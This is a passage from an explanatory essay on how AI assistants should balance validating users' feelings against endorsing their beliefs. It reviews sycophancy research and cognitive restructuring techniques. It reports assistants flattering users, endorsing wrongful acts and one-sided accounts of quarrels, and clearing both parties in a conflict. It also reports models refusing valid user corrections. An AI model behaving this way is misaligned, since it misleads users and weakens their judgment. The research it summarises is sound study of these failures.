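# When an AI Assistant Should Validate a User's Beliefs and When It Should Challenge Them

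## What is the difference between validating a person and agreeing with a belief?

Many people talk about their own lives with AI assistants, which are programs built on large language models. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 639,000 conversations with the company's assistant, Claude. In roughly 6% of them, the user wanted advice on what to do in their own life, and about one in eight of those conversations concerned a relationship. In such conversations, users express many beliefs about themselves, other people and how things will turn out, and the assistant has to go along with them, question them or dispute them. Most research so far concerns sycophancy, which is an assistant's tendency to go along with users too easily. Psychotherapists have faced the same choice for much longer.

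Consider a message of a common kind:

> I texted my sister three days ago and she hasn't answered. She has cut me out of her life. It hurts, and I'm not going to her wedding.

The user's message contains an event, an inference, a feeling and a plan. Their sister hasn't replied for three days, and they infer that she has cut them out of her life. They feel hurt and plan to stay away from the wedding. An assistant that responds to the message as a whole will tend to accept all four parts or dispute all four, and neither is appropriate.

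### Validation and endorsement

Validating a person means telling them that their feeling or reaction is understandable, while endorsing a belief or plan means affirming that it is true or right. *Communication in youth mental health clinical encounters* (Bergen, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2022) defines validation as understanding and accepting another person's inner experience, "distinct from agreement or approval". Harvard Health's *Validation*, written for a general audience, similarly defines it as showing that you understand someone's feelings and point of view, even if you disagree. Therapists distinguish several levels of validation, which Hadjiosif outlines in *From strategy to process*.

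In reply to the sister message, an assistant might write, "Three days without a word from your sister would hurt most people." That ties the hurt to the event and leaves open what the silence means. "It's awful when your own sister cuts you off" sounds just as kind, but it accepts the user's conclusion that the sister has cut them off. Stock phrases can easily blur this distinction. The coding scheme in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) lists "That makes sense" as validation, and often it is. But in reply to this message, it could mean that the hurt makes sense, or the conclusion, or the decision about the wedding, and a user in pain may well hear all three.

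A true statement can also fail to validate the person. Bergen and colleagues analysed video recordings of emergency assessments of young people in crisis. In one, a patient in tears wished to be sedated and wake up to find it all gone. The practitioner replied, correctly, that unfortunately that doesn't happen. The patient began to sob, and the assessment had to pause.

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely comfort and agreement are linked in an assistant's replies. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answered 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or looking for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no instruction about its role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other language models scored the replies for nine behaviours, which a statistical analysis sorted into three groups. Soothe covers comfort, including validation.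 Reframe covers other ways of seeing the situation, and Endorse covers agreement with the user's account of what caused the trouble or who was in the wrong. Soothe and Endorse correlated at 0.04, so how comforting a reply was barely predicted whether it agreed with the user. Both roles produced more comfort than the default. The friend role also produced more endorsement and less reframing, while the therapist role produced less endorsement and more reframing.

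The difference between validating a person and agreeing with a belief is easier to define than to spot in a finished reply. When 94 American adults rated a subset of the replies, their majority vote identified 18 of the 30 endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both marked. The trained raters also had trouble agreeing on Endorse, scoring 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.80 for Soothe. Chi and colleagues don't count every endorsement as a fault, since a user who really has been treated badly may need to hear it said.

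### What could settle a belief, and who is better placed to know

Whether an assistant should endorse a belief depends partly on what kind of belief it is. It helps to sort beliefs by what would settle whether they are right.

Observation or a record settles a checkable fact, such as whether the text to the sister was delivered. The assistant usually knows more than the user about public facts, but less about whatever is in front of the user. The educator Mike Caulfield, in *"AI sycophancy" is not always harmful*, describes a tool he built to reconstruct film scenes. He gave it a short description of a scene from *Romancing the Stone* that was on his television, to find out who played one of the parts. The tool replied that there was no evidence of such a scene and that he had probably misremembered it. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that Google's model,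 with training data that ended in 2024 and no internet connection, rejected what the researcher Andrej Karpathy told it about the year and accused him of trickery. Both users could check for themselves, while the models relied on stored patterns. Caulfield does want correction when he mistypes a title or confuses two characters, but he argues that a fixed rule of correcting users can't work when the corrector is itself sometimes wrong.

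"She has cut me out of her life" is a different kind of belief, an interpretation of what someone else is thinking. The sister knows best what she thinks, but she is not in the conversation. The user has years of history with her and the assistant has four short statements, so the user is better placed to judge than the assistant, though perhaps not well placed. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley) reports 25 experiments on whether imagining another person's point of view helps people judge what that person thinks or feels. Most people expect it to help, but it reduced self-centred errors without making the judgments more accurate, and if anything made them slightly less accurate. Talking to the other person did help. The experiments tested people, not language models, but an assistant that imagines the sister's side also gains no new information about her. Its explanation of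 what she is "really" thinking is therefore just another guess.

Even if the sister is staying silent on purpose, the belief that "she doesn't care about me" would need separate evidence. In the experiments in *Ghosting* (2024), when someone ended a relationship by ignoring the other person's attempts at contact, the person being ignored underestimated how much the other still cared about their well-being. Three days without a text is a very different situation, though.

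A prediction can't be checked until later. The user's plan probably rests on one, perhaps something like "She'll ignore me all day if I go." An assistant may know how such things usually go, but the user may know something particular that changes the odds. Caulfield imagines a spreadsheet that rejects a user's forecast of next year's income because last year's was half as much. The user knows that a contract is about to come through, so their forecast is better than the software's, even though the software has the better general rule.

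No observation could show whether a wedding matters more than a quarrel. Users have the last word on their own values and preferences, and an assistant can at most point out a downside or a conflict with something else the user has said. In the message, whether to attend is the user's choice, but the reason given for staying away is an inference that could be false. An assistant can question that reason and still leave the choice to the user. Caulfield defends a person's "right to be wrong", which fits this case well.

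A user's report of their own experience, such as "It hurts," is about as reliable as anything they could say. *Defining pain-validation*, a paper on chronic pain, makes belief the first element of validation, meaning that the listener accepts that the pain is real for the person reporting it, and its absolute level hardly matters. The user's authority doesn't extend to causes, though. "It hurts because she has cut me off" combines a report of pain with an interpretation of what another person is thinking.

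### Degrees of challenge

A challenge is any response that prompts a person to re-examine a belief, and most challenges are milder than a contradiction. The gentlest is to reflect the belief back: "You've heard nothing for three days, and you've taken that to mean she wants you out of her life." This adds no opinion, but it separates the event from the conclusion, so the user can see that the conclusion is an inference. In an anecdote from Harvard Health, a mother in a stand-off with her daughter said only, "You really don't want to go", and the daughter then decided for herself to go. This is a single case, but it shows how a reflection can leave people room to change their minds without asking them to.

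An open question, such as "Has anything happened between you lately that makes you read it that way?", requires a little more of the user. It may also bring out a fact that changes the interpretation, such as a fight last month. The assistant can then offer an alternative, such as "Could she be behind on all her messages?" It must present this as a possibility, because "she's probably just busy" is as much a guess about the sister as the user's own explanation, even if it is more comfortable. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses almost those words as an example of reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Such reassurance is harmless once, but it can delay an honest look at the situation when an assistant repeats it for weeks.

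Flat correction is the strongest form of challenge, and it has only a narrow use here. The assistant can justify saying "Three days of silence doesn't show that she has cut you off," but not "She hasn't cut you off," because it doesn't know whether she has.

Developers can use instructions to set how strongly an assistant pushes back. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares two of these. One is to consider whether a user's claim is correct and point out problems gently. The other, which is blunter, is to treat claims as hypotheses and say clearly when the user is wrong. Anderson and colleagues propose that the pushback increase with the stakes, from a nudge to a challenge to a suggestion of outside help. The assistant would give a short reason each time, and the user could overrule it. They are worried partly about reactance, the resistance people put up when they feel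 pressed to think or act in a certain way.

Clinicians have methods for this choice. In cognitive restructuring, a part of cognitive behavioural therapy, a person learns to identify, test and revise automatic thoughts, which are quick interpretations that they take for fact. "She has cut me out of her life" may be one. In Socratic questioning, a clinician asks questions that help a person examine the evidence for a belief and draw their own conclusion. In motivational interviewing, a counsellor draws out a person's own reasons for change instead of arguing for it, so this method is more relevant to the wedding than to the sister's silence.

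### Sycophancy and its opposite

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or praise a user beyond what the evidence or merit supports. For questions with a known answer, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines sycophantic agreement as repeating a user's false claim when the model gives the right answer if asked neutrally. Repeating a true claim counts as genuine agreement. This test can't be applied to the sister message, because nobody in the conversation knows the answer. Anderson and colleagues' definition fits better: agreement is sycophantic when it is unjustified, for instance because the evidence is weak. By that definition, "yes, she has cut you off" would be sycophantic even if it were true. Anthropic applies the same standard when it faults a model for agreeing, after hearing only one side, that a user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them.

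This definition separates validation from sycophancy, though even specialists confuse the two. One expert quoted in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026) said that "sycophancy helps" because it is important to validate. Others objected to a system that "just keeps agreeing" and wanted agreement to lead to some challenge. Using separate terms for validation and endorsement resolves much of this disagreement.

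An assistant can also make the opposite mistake of reflexive contradiction, disputing what users say whether or not they are right. Careless training against sycophancy can cause this. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports a test on 1,000 questions that models had first answered wrongly. A simulated user then hesitantly suggested the right answer. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted the correction only 27.4% to 46.7% of the time. The paper's own training method raised acceptance to between 64.8% and 79.6%, so models can learn to resist pressure without rejecting corrections this often. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that yielding to empty pressure and updating on real evidence use overlapping parts of a model's network, which helps explain why attempts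 to suppress sycophancy often make models worse at updating on evidence.

### Why training can favour agreement

After training a model to predict text and then to imitate sample answers to instructions, developers use preference training. Human or AI judges compare candidate answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the assistant towards answers that score well. If judges even slightly favour answers that side with the user, the reward model can learn that bias and the adjustment can increase it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when this happens. For light training, the change in how often a model agrees with a user's false belief is roughly β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting), where p is how often it agreed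 beforehand and β is the strength of the training. Agreement increases when agreeing earns a higher average reward than correcting, but hardly changes if the model almost never agreed beforehand. To see how often agreeing earns more, the researchers took factual questions to which a user had attached a wrong belief, and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Agreeing earned the higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the top-scoring answer made models more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the rest. OpenAI described a related fault in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025. As Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* recounts, a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings weakened the one that had limited sycophancy.

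Preference training may contribute less to sycophancy than this suggests. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training, on three measures of sycophancy. By the end of the sample-answer stage, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The result does not contradict Shapira and colleagues, whose formula allows sycophancy to fall as well as rise, but it is evidence against treating the judges' taste as the main cause. That taste could still have had an indirect effect, because larger models that had been through preference training wrote a sizable share of the sample answers.

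## How readily do assistants agree, and what does that do to people?

Assistants have a strong tendency to side with users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, put 11,587 prompts to 11 language models and compared the replies with human judgments. Four were commercial systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven were publicly downloadable models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. Another model classified whether each reply explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned to do. The score, which measures endorsement rather than comfort, is the share of approving replies among those that took a clear position.

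On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, people approved of the action 39% of the time, and the models' average approval rate was 48% higher. Another 2,000 prompts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether they were at fault. The researchers kept only posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models still approved in 51% of cases. The remaining prompts described potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work, and the models approved of 47% of them.

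In one exchange reprinted by The Decoder, someone who had left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins asked if that was wrong. The top answer on Reddit explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o answered that it wasn't wrong, described the user's intention to clean up as "commendable" and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

The paper's headline figure is that models affirm users' actions 49% more often than people do. This is probably a gap in percentage points, because the human approval rate on the Reddit posts is zero, so a relative increase can't be calculated. The rate is zero because of how the researchers picked the posts. In a random sample of quarrels, the person asking would often be right, and agreeing with them wouldn't be a mistake. Reddit voters may be harsher than most people, but the result held up when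 the researchers used paid online raters instead. Voters, raters and models all heard only one side of each quarrel.

### Newer models

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested newer models than GPT-4o on posts from the same forum: ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They sent each post through both the consumer app and the programming interface that developers use. They scored the replies for four behaviours: validating the user, softening criticism, accepting the user's framing, and siding with the user in a conflict. Averaged over these behaviours, the rate was 81.6% in the app and 63.6% through the programming interface for ChatGPT, 63.8% and 45.4% for Claude, and 57.4% and 47.1% for Gemini. Only DeepSeek was less sycophantic in its app, at 60.5% against 68.3%. Because nearly all earlier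 studies used the programming interface, most published figures may understate how sycophantic assistants are in the apps the public uses.

These averages can't be compared with Cheng and colleagues' 51%, and they probably include a lot of harmless tact. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite human comments that told posters they were in the wrong, so that the comments acknowledged the poster's point of view. The rewrites kept the verdict 97.9% of the time, but they scored much higher for sycophancy on a scale that includes the first three of Klem and Peters' behaviours. The scale therefore partly measures validation, which a considerate critic can offer without changing the verdict. In a separate test, 200 people rated such rewrites of human comments 1.5 points better than the originals on a seven-point scale, and thought the poster more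 likely to listen to them.

The fourth behaviour, telling both sides of a conflict that they are not at fault, is harder to explain away. Klem and Peters gave each model the same conflict twice, told once by each party, and asked only for a verdict. They counted a model as sycophantic if it cleared both. DeepSeek did so in 82.3% of conflicts through its programming interface and in 43.0% through its app. Both people in a conflict can be blameless, but they are unlikely to be blameless that often, especially as Reddit readers had blamed one of them in these conflicts.

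Newer models are not reliably less sycophantic than older ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports mean sycophancy scores of 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48 for three generations of Google's Gemini, so the third undid most of the second's increase. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and saw no clear trend in sycophancy over time.

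### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults to test how this affects people. They fixed their hypotheses and analyses in advance. In two of the experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum. Each read either a reply that took their side or one that agreed with the readers who had found the poster at fault. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either took their side or didn't. The researchers checked that the affirming model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do.

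People who used the affirming model to discuss a conflict from their own lives rated themselves more in the right, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale, or about 25%. They were also less willing to apologise, make things better or change something about themselves, by 0.49 points, or about 10%. The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas, where people's belief that they were in the right rose by 43% to 62% and their willingness to make amends fell by 21% to 28%. This difference isn't surprising, since people know more about a real quarrel than a paragraph could tell them and have usually made up their minds about it.

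People reported these intentions straight after the conversation and may not have acted on them. The closest measure of behaviour is a message that participants in the imagined dilemmas wrote to the other person. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one.

People whom the model affirmed also trusted it 6% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair". Participants who were told that an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who were told that a human had, but it influenced both groups equally. People felt just as right, and were just as willing to make amends, whether the reply was written in a warm, human style or a neutral, machine-like one. This suggests that the effects came from the endorsement rather than the warmth.

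The experiments don't show how much of the difference came from the affirming replies and how much from the critical ones, because every participant got one or the other. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people tended to read those as approval. Conlon and Schwardmann object that such a comparison can't show how an assistant affects someone who would otherwise have consulted nobody. In a later experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either an affirming or a neutral model. After one conversation, the affirmed group didn't blame the other person more or take their perspective less than the neutral group did. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so this doesn't count as a failed replication, but it does make it more likely that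 part of their result came from criticism making people humbler.

Warning people that an assistant may be sycophantic doesn't seem to protect them from its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with GPT-4o, which was instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and justified. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted it slightly less than people who saw no banner, but they felt about as much in the right and were no more willing to make amends. Because everyone talked to the affirming model, the experiment tests the effect of the warning, not the effect of sycophancy itself.

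All these studies recruited ordinary adults, not people with delusions, for whom agreement carries further dangers.

### How true statements can mislead

Cheng and colleagues also found that affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. Such an omission can mislead even when every statement in the reply is true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains how this happens and tests the explanation on 557 people, using a version of a classic puzzle.

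Participants had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6 in a game run by an AI agent. In each of three rounds, they saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people start with a narrower guess, such as "goes up by two". If the agent then offers 8-10-12, the sequence follows the rule but also fits the wrong guess. The sequence 2-8-14 follows the rule too, and would show that the guess is wrong.

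A sensible person who sees 8-10-12 has reason to become more confident in the wrong guess, "even numbers going up by two". If the numbers run up to 100, only 48 sequences fit that guess, while 125,000 fit the broader rule, "any three even numbers". If the agent were drawing at random from the sequences that fit the rule, 8-10-12 would be about 2,600 times as likely under the guess as under the broader rule, so seeing it should count heavily in favour of the guess. The person's reasoning is sound if the agent draws at random, but in this case it didn't.

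Someone who reasons by Bayes' rule updates their belief in a hypothesis h in proportion to p(d | h) × p(h), where p(h) is how likely they thought h was before seeing a new example d, and p(d | h) is how likely d would be if h were true. When examples come from the world, their accumulation favours the hypothesis closest to the truth. But a sycophantic agent draws its examples from p(d | h\*), where h\* is the user's current guess, so each example raises the user's confidence in h\* whether or not it is right. Across many users with different starting guesses, average belief in each hypothesis doesn't change, so the group learns nothing even as its members grow more confident. This can happen even if no user is biased or wants flattery, because they mistake selected examples for a fair sample.

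The researchers varied how the agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, chose its sequences:

| How the agent chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth condition, the agent was told to praise the user's thinking but given no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% of people found the rule. The uninstructed agent matters most because it had much the same effect as the agent told to confirm guesses. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often. About 70% of them still failed, and the steep fall in their confidence suggests that many learned only that their guess was wrong, though this was better than becoming more confident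 in a wrong guess.

The puzzle is abstract, and participants had little at stake. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences was small enough to be chance, so the result about confidence is firmer. Batista and Griffiths point out that a model may take a stated guess as a request to verify it and look for supporting examples, so the uninstructed agent's behaviour need not come from a tendency to please.

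The same thing could easily happen with the sister who hasn't replied. An assistant could truthfully say that some people end relationships by going silent, and that three days is a long time for someone who usually answers within the hour. If it leaves out that people planning a wedding lose track of their messages, the user will come away more convinced that she has cut them off, even though they know no more about her than before.

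### When the assistant also brings information

The strongest evidence against all this comes from the main experiment in Conlon and Schwardmann. It covered 30 decisions that economists often study, such as how to invest some money, how much to give a stranger or how much tax someone owes. Each of 1,510 American adults faced ten of them. For each decision, they said which way they were leaning, then decided either straight away or after chatting with an assistant for a few minutes. Some chatted with an ordinary assistant and others with one that was instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. Unlike Cheng and colleagues' experiments, this one could compare decisions made with and without an assistant.

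The ordinary version was sycophantic by the researchers' measure. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported the user's leaning. Talking to it still moved people away from their initial leanings. The gap between the choices of people who had started on opposite sides shrank by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. Of 249 researchers who had predicted the outcome, 82.3% expected the gap to grow. The more sycophantic version shrank the gap less, but didn't widen it.

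Sycophancy did push people towards what they already thought, but a stronger effect outweighed it, which Conlon and Schwardmann think came from the information the assistant provided. An assistant that flatters a user can still give useful information, such as how to calculate a tax bill. On decisions that had a correct answer, people who used the ordinary assistant were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations.

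That may be why the result differs from the number puzzle, where the agent's sequences were all the evidence people had. A personal quarrel is probably closer to the puzzle. An assistant that knows so little about the sister, for example, has less to offer that could offset its agreement. None of the 30 decisions concerned a conflict in the participants' own lives, and few gave them a reason to defend how they had behaved. The experiment is good evidence that a sycophantic assistant can still improve decisions, but it is much weaker evidence for relationship advice, where Anthropic's study of real conversations found sycophancy most often.

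### What users say they get from it

Some users know that their assistant is agreeable and are glad of it. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) searched the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT for words connected with sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. They estimated that about 10% of the discussion was positive about such behaviour and about 9.5% expressed serious concern. The defenders included people who were dealing with trauma, had low self-esteem or had few others to talk to. Some said that a chatbot's affirmation had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis, and a few said it had saved their lives.

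Some of what the commenters defended isn't sycophancy. One, who claimed to work in mental health, praised GPT-4o for telling people that it took courage to seek support. That validates a person in difficulty without accepting any particular belief about what happened. Another defended a chatbot that had apparently never challenged a woman going through a divorce, saying this was exactly what she needed. That is closer to endorsement, and whether it helped her depends on facts that no commenter could know.

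Users also had specific complaints. One user with health anxiety became more anxious after asking for statistics about illnesses, which the chatbot supplied without question. Another abandoned a project after realising that the chatbot's enthusiasm for it had been flattery. Noshin and colleagues conclude that developers should adjust how much a chatbot affirms users to suit the context, instead of trying to remove affirmation altogether.

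Posts like these are good evidence of what people value and why, but not of what agreement does to their judgment, because being wrongly convinced by an assistant feels much the same as being rightly convinced. Cheng and colleagues' participants, for example, described the affirming model as objective. The search terms also favoured people who had already noticed sycophancy, so the users it misled most may be missing. The percentages come from counting words in the discussion, which makes them a rough guide even to opinion on one forum.

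For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, eight of whom kept diaries for four weeks. Several had given up therapy or couldn't get it, often because of the cost, and others didn't want to burden their friends. Participants valued having something that listened without judging and helped them put feelings into words. They also described becoming dependent on it and hearing only their own side, but many kept using it anyway. For some, the realistic alternative to an agreeable chatbot was talking to nobody, and Cheng and colleagues didn't compare those two options in their experiments.

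### Three weeks of agreement

Given a choice, many people prefer an assistant that agrees with them. In another of the experiments by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 500 people described a personal situation and had short conversations about it with affirming, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o, without knowing which was which. When asked which version they would like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the affirming one. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, by contrast, found the more sycophantic assistant less useful and less enjoyable. The results may differ because people want agreement about their lives but information about their investments, or because the ordinary assistant in Conlon and Schwardmann's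 study was already as agreeable as participants liked.

The same team ran the only experiment here that lasted longer than a single session. They assigned 1,364 American adults to an affirming, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about possibly unwise things they had done or were considering. By the end, people with the affirming assistant only slightly preferred to take personal problems to friends and family. Their preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale than that of people with the neutral assistant. They were also a little less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of seven), though they didn't spend less time with other people. The researchers' analysis suggests they were less satisfied because they compared those interactions with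 the affirming assistant, which made them feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did.

The effects on judgment were milder than the shorter experiments might suggest. The affirmed group showed no less intellectual humility than the neutral group and felt no more certain of their views, but they felt more certain than people whom an assistant had challenged. Here too, some of the difference between the affirmed and challenged groups seems to come from the challenge making people less certain.

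The social effects are small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure, not a main outcome. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and had no memory of earlier conversations. An assistant with memory, which many people now use, might make users feel even better understood. Three weeks is also too short to tell whether the effects would grow or level off.

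## Which beliefs does cognitive restructuring challenge, and how?

Cognitive restructuring deals with people's interpretations of events. Aaron Beck, the psychiatrist who developed cognitive therapy, proposed that an event upsets someone through the meaning they give it. In the version given in *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy*, an event triggers an automatic thought, which triggers a negative emotion, so correcting a distorted thought should reduce the distress. The thought also shapes what the person does next. In Beck's model, the sister's silence hurts because the user takes it to mean "She has cut me out of her life", and the same thought leads to the plan to miss the wedding. Someone who thought she was busy might be mildly annoyed and text her again.

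The model explains why a feeling can make sense even when the belief behind it is false, since anyone who believed their sister had cut them off would be hurt. It also explains how a false belief can last. If the user stays away from the wedding, they will never find out how their sister would have greeted them.

### A thought record for the sister message

Therapists often teach restructuring with a worksheet called a thought record. In the version used for *Imagery Rescripting Versus Cognitive Restructuring for Social Anxiety*, people wrote down the evidence for and against a negative belief about themselves, considered other explanations, and reworded the belief into something more helpful. The exercise took about 24 minutes on average. On many thought records, people also rate from 0 to 100 how strong the feeling is and how far they believe the thought, at the start and again at the end.

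The sister message gives the situation, the feeling and the thought. The other entries below are invented, because only the user could provide the real ones.

| Step | What the user might write |
|---|---|
| Situation | I texted my sister on Monday. It's Thursday and she hasn't answered. |
| Feeling | Hurt: 80 |
| Automatic thought | She has cut me out of her life. Belief: 85 |
| Evidence for | She usually answers within the hour. We argued about the guest list last month. |
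| Evidence against | We've spoken twice since the argument. She sent me the hotel details last week. She also went quiet for days when she was moving house. |
| Alternative | She may be annoyed with me, or the wedding may be taking up all her time. Three days of silence doesn't tell me which. |
| New ratings | Belief in the original thought: 35. Hurt: 50 |

The situation should include only what a bystander could have seen. If the user wrote "My sister is ignoring me" there, they would be recording their conclusion as a fact, which would leave little to question in the rest of the exercise. The belief rating lets people change their minds by degrees, since lowering a rating from 85 to 35 is easier than admitting they were wrong.

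An assistant should hear out the user's own reasons for a belief before raising doubts about them. A therapist who hurried to the evidence against a belief would be selecting evidence to undermine it, much as the agent in Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle selected evidence to support it. "I feel cut off" shouldn't be listed as evidence for or against the thought, because in Beck's model the thought produced that feeling.

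The alternative has to be something the user can believe after reading both lists. The argument over the guest list makes "She adores me and is just busy" hard to believe. In the example, the hurt falls less than the belief does, which is reasonable because three days without an answer is unpleasant whatever the cause. The exercise would not have failed if the belief had stayed at 85, since the user might have had good evidence for it.

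### Which thoughts are worth testing

People have too many automatic thoughts in a day to examine them all, so therapists look for one that causes much of the distress, affects what the person is going to do, and could be tested against evidence. "She has cut me out of her life" meets all three criteria. "Families always let you down" might hurt as much, but it is too vague to test. It is easy to check whether the sister also took a while to answer last month's text, but that doesn't matter much by itself.

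Some thoughts become testable once the person rewords them. For example, "She doesn't care about me" could become "If I tell her I'm hurt, she won't want to talk about it." The therapy skills questionnaire used in *Cognitive Versus Behavioral Skills in CBT for Depressed Adolescents* (Webb, Stanton and colleagues, 2019) includes this rewording as a separate skill, alongside looking for other explanations and weighing the evidence.

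Judith Beck writes in the Beck Institute's *Why CBT Therapists Don't Challenge Clients' Cognitions and Why It Matters* (2024) that therapists often can't tell in advance how accurate a client's thought is, and that it may be entirely correct. Her examples are "I'm going to run out of money" and "My partner is cheating on me." The restructuring programme described in *Trauma-focused therapies for post-traumatic stress in psychosis* allows for this. After evaluating a distressing thought, the person either develops an alternative or draws up a detailed plan of action.

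Suppose the sister has told a cousin that she wants no more contact. Looking for more evidence against the thought would no longer help. The user and the therapist could instead work on practical questions, such as whether to write to her and what to do about the wedding. They could also look at what the user takes the estrangement to mean. If the user thinks, "She has cut me off, so there must be something wrong with me," the user can test that conclusion, because the estrangement doesn't prove it.

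Other accounts of the method make less allowance for the thought being true. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* lists four steps: the person identifies the thought, identifies how it is distorted, challenges the distortion and rebuts the thought. Anyone who follows that order has assumed by the second step that the thought is distorted. This may be a fair assumption about a depressed patient whose therapist has heard similar thoughts for weeks, but it is a poor one about a stranger whose sister has stopped answering, and an assistant that made it would risk arguing people out of true beliefs.

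### Finding out together

In cognitive therapy, the therapist and client treat the client's thought as a hypothesis and look at the evidence for it together, an approach called collaborative empiricism. Judith Beck writes that therapists don't challenge clients' thoughts, by which she means that they don't tell clients they are wrong. She argues that telling them so rarely changes their minds and can make the therapist seem unsympathetic or untrustworthy. Asking a client to test a thought is still a challenge in the broader sense.

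Beck's example is a client she calls Brenda, who heard from nobody over a weekend and concluded that no one cared about her. Beck summarised what had happened, what Brenda had thought and how sad she had felt. She then asked how much Brenda believed the thought and asked permission to look at it. Beck granted that Brenda's daughter might not care, then asked whether anything else could explain why her daughter hadn't called. Brenda remembered that her daughter had a big project due that week, but she still wasn't sure. Beck reminded her that her daughter usually visited on Sundays and had organised a birthday party for her the month before. Brenda eventually decided that the thought wasn't true, and Beck suggested writing something down for the next time she felt lonely.

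Much of the evidence that persuaded Brenda came from Beck, who knew about the visits from earlier conversations and already had good reason to think the thought was false. An assistant could ask similar questions about the sister, but it would have no such facts to contribute and no grounds for steering the user towards a particular answer. The conversation is also a teaching example chosen by an advocate of the method, so it shows how restructuring is meant to go, which may not be how it usually goes.

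When the client can't settle the matter from memory, a therapist may suggest a behavioural experiment. The client writes down a prediction, does something that could prove it wrong, and compares the result with what they expected. The user might predict, with 75% confidence, "If I ring my sister and ask whether she's upset with me, she'll refuse to talk," and then ring her. The user can learn more from the call than from another half-hour with a worksheet that contains only what they remember, because the sister knows whether she's upset.

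An experiment needs to be able to produce evidence against the thought as well as for it. Sending another text would be a poor test, because more silence would be as ambiguous as the first three days of it. A phone call could bring bad news, so it makes sense to decide beforehand what the user will do if the prediction comes true.

### Does challenging the thought do the work?

In *Cognitive Restructuring*, Clark (2013) calls restructuring the core therapeutic ingredient of cognitive therapy. If that is right, the therapy should work less well without it. Jacobson, Dobson and colleagues (1996) tested this in *A component analysis of cognitive-behavioral treatment for depression*. They randomly assigned 150 outpatients with major depression to one of three treatments. One group received only behavioural activation, in which people do more of the activities likely to lift their mood. A second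 group also learned to modify automatic thoughts, and a third received full cognitive therapy, which adds work on the deeper beliefs presumed to underlie those thoughts.

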